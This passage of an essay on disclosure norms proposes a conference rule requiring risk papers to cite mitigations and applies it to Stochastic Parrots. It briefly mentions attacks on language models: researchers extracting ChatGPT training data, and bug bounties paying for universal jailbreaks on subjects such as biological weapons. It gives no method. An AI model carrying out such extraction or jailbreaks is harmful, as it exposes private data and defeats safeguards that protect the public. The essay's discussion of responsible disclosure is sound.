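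In some of these cases, the maker had blocked the route an earlier attack took but hadn't corrected the underlying mistake, so attackers found another way to reach it. In another, Apple's programmers properly fixed a flaw in the company's browser engine in 2013 but accidentally brought it back in 2016 while reorganising the code, and attackers were exploiting it by early 2022. A published analysis lets outsiders look for such variants and check that a fix stays in place.

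Stone's figures show that old flaws are a good guide to new attacks. They don't mean that half of all patches fail, because the review started from successful attacks. If makers had patched 2,000 serious flaws in the preceding years (an invented number), nine variants would be fewer than one for every 200 patches. Publishing the analysis also carries risks, because criminals read it too and some users will be slow to install the fix.

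### Disclosing flaws in AI systems

Researchers have already used this procedure for language models. When Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output some of its training data in 2023, they told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. They also warned that blocking their attack would be much easier than stopping the model from memorising text.

There is no obvious place to report many AI flaws. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed that outsiders report them on a standard form, with enough detail for the company to reproduce the problem. Companies would accept reports about harms such as bias as well as security holes, and would promise not to sue or ban people who look for flaws in good faith. A shared centre would pass reports on to other companies, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others.

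OpenAI's first bug bounty, which paid outsiders to report flaws, opened in 2023 and excluded complaints about its models' output. By 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic were offering up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks on subjects such as biological weapons, though OpenAI required participants to sign confidentiality agreements. In 2026, OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks reported to it in GPT-5.6, while Anthropic disputed the one claimed for Fable 5.

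NeurIPS tells authors who expose a security flaw to follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. This works well if the owner accepts a deadline. But if the procedures include a confidentiality agreement that forbids publication without permission, an author who follows them lets the owner veto publication. The USENIX guidelines require authors to tell the maker promptly, but they don't let the maker decide when authors may publish.

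### A sample rule

One rule could combine the most useful parts of these practices. The version below is a synthesis, and no conference has adopted it.

1. Authors cite the main public mitigations for the harm they describe, and state briefly how much each one seems to reduce it and how good the evidence is. If they searched and found none, they write that.
2. The duty covers work that appeared at least three months before the submission deadline, and the paper states the cut-off date. If a reviewer points out something newer, the authors mention it in the final version.
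3. A reviewer who thinks a mitigation is missing names it, gives a public source, and explains which statement in the paper it would change. To ask for a lower estimate of the harm, the reviewer also needs test results that meet the standards for a maker's own claim.
4. A reviewer may not recommend rejection because a mitigation exists, or because the authors offer none. If ignoring a mitigation has made the main conclusion wrong, the authors get a chance to correct it, and the conference may reject the paper if they refuse.
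5. A reviewer who works for the system's maker declares this and comments on the paper without recommending a decision.
6. If the paper is about a named system, its maker has 30 days after acceptance to write a reply of up to one page. The conference publishes the reply beside the paper, marked as unreviewed, along with any answer from the authors. A late reply doesn't delay the paper.
7. If the paper would help attackers, the authors tell the maker first and wait until there is a fix or 90 days have passed, whichever comes sooner.

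The three months and the 30 days are arbitrary, and a conference could reasonably choose other periods. Publishing a reply has some precedent. Hantke and colleagues describe how the chairs of security conferences have occasionally accepted a controversial paper and attached a statement about its ethics. A reply would let a company show the same readers its evidence without letting it block the paper.

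### The 2020 paper under this rule

*Stochastic Parrots* was submitted to a conference whose deadline was around 8 October 2020, so the cut-off for prior work would have been early July. The paper would have needed a few more sentences on removing gender bias from word embeddings, because both the methods and the retest of them were published before then. It already discussed smaller and more efficient models, so a reviewer who wanted more on energy would have had to name the research that Dean mentioned and explain what it changed.

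A well-informed reviewer could have challenged the 284-tonne carbon figure by pointing to Google's published description of its architecture search, and the authors would then have had to correct the number. They would not have had to include Google's full correction, which came out after the paper.

Google's reply would have included the assertion that it had engineered its products to avoid the problems. If Google had added its energy measurements, readers would have found the correction next to the mistake, and fewer of them might have repeated it. If it had offered only the assertion, readers could have seen that there was no evidence behind it. The paper would not have helped attackers, so nobody would have had to wait 90 days.

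A conference rule requiring risk papers to cite existing mitigations would have improved *Stochastic Parrots* by adding a few sentences and one number, but it wouldn't have prevented the dispute between Google and Gebru. The conference accepted the paper anyway, and it has no power over what an employer orders its staff to do. For the rule to have helped, Google would have had to apply it in its own pre-publication review. Gebru would then have received a list of missing studies that she could respond to.

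### What the rule would cost

Authors would have to spend time searching for mitigations, which would be hardest for small teams and for people outside the field that develops them. A sociologist who studies hiring software may not know where engineers publish their debiasing methods. Conferences with strict page limits could put the account of mitigations in an appendix, as NeurIPS does with its checklist, but authors would still have to write it.

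Reviewers, who are already busy, would also have more to do. Submissions to the main security conferences have more than doubled since 2020, according to research that Hantke and colleagues cite. Working out how a missing study would change an estimate takes longer than writing that the authors have overlooked important work. Some reviewers would probably drop a valid objection to avoid the work, which would make the paper worse. The conference would also lose the recommendations, though not the comments, of company engineers, who are sometimes the only reviewers who know how a system works.

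Makers could no longer stop a paper by saying that they had fixed the problem, so warnings would sometimes be outdated when they appeared. A large company can assign someone to write a page in 30 days, but the volunteers behind a popular open model may not manage it for every paper that mentions their model, and readers could mistake their silence for an admission. A reply could also make a company look better than it should if readers overlooked the label and assumed that reviewers had checked the company's numbers. A company with good evidence that it can't safely publish would be worst off, because its reply would look the same as one from a company with no evidence.
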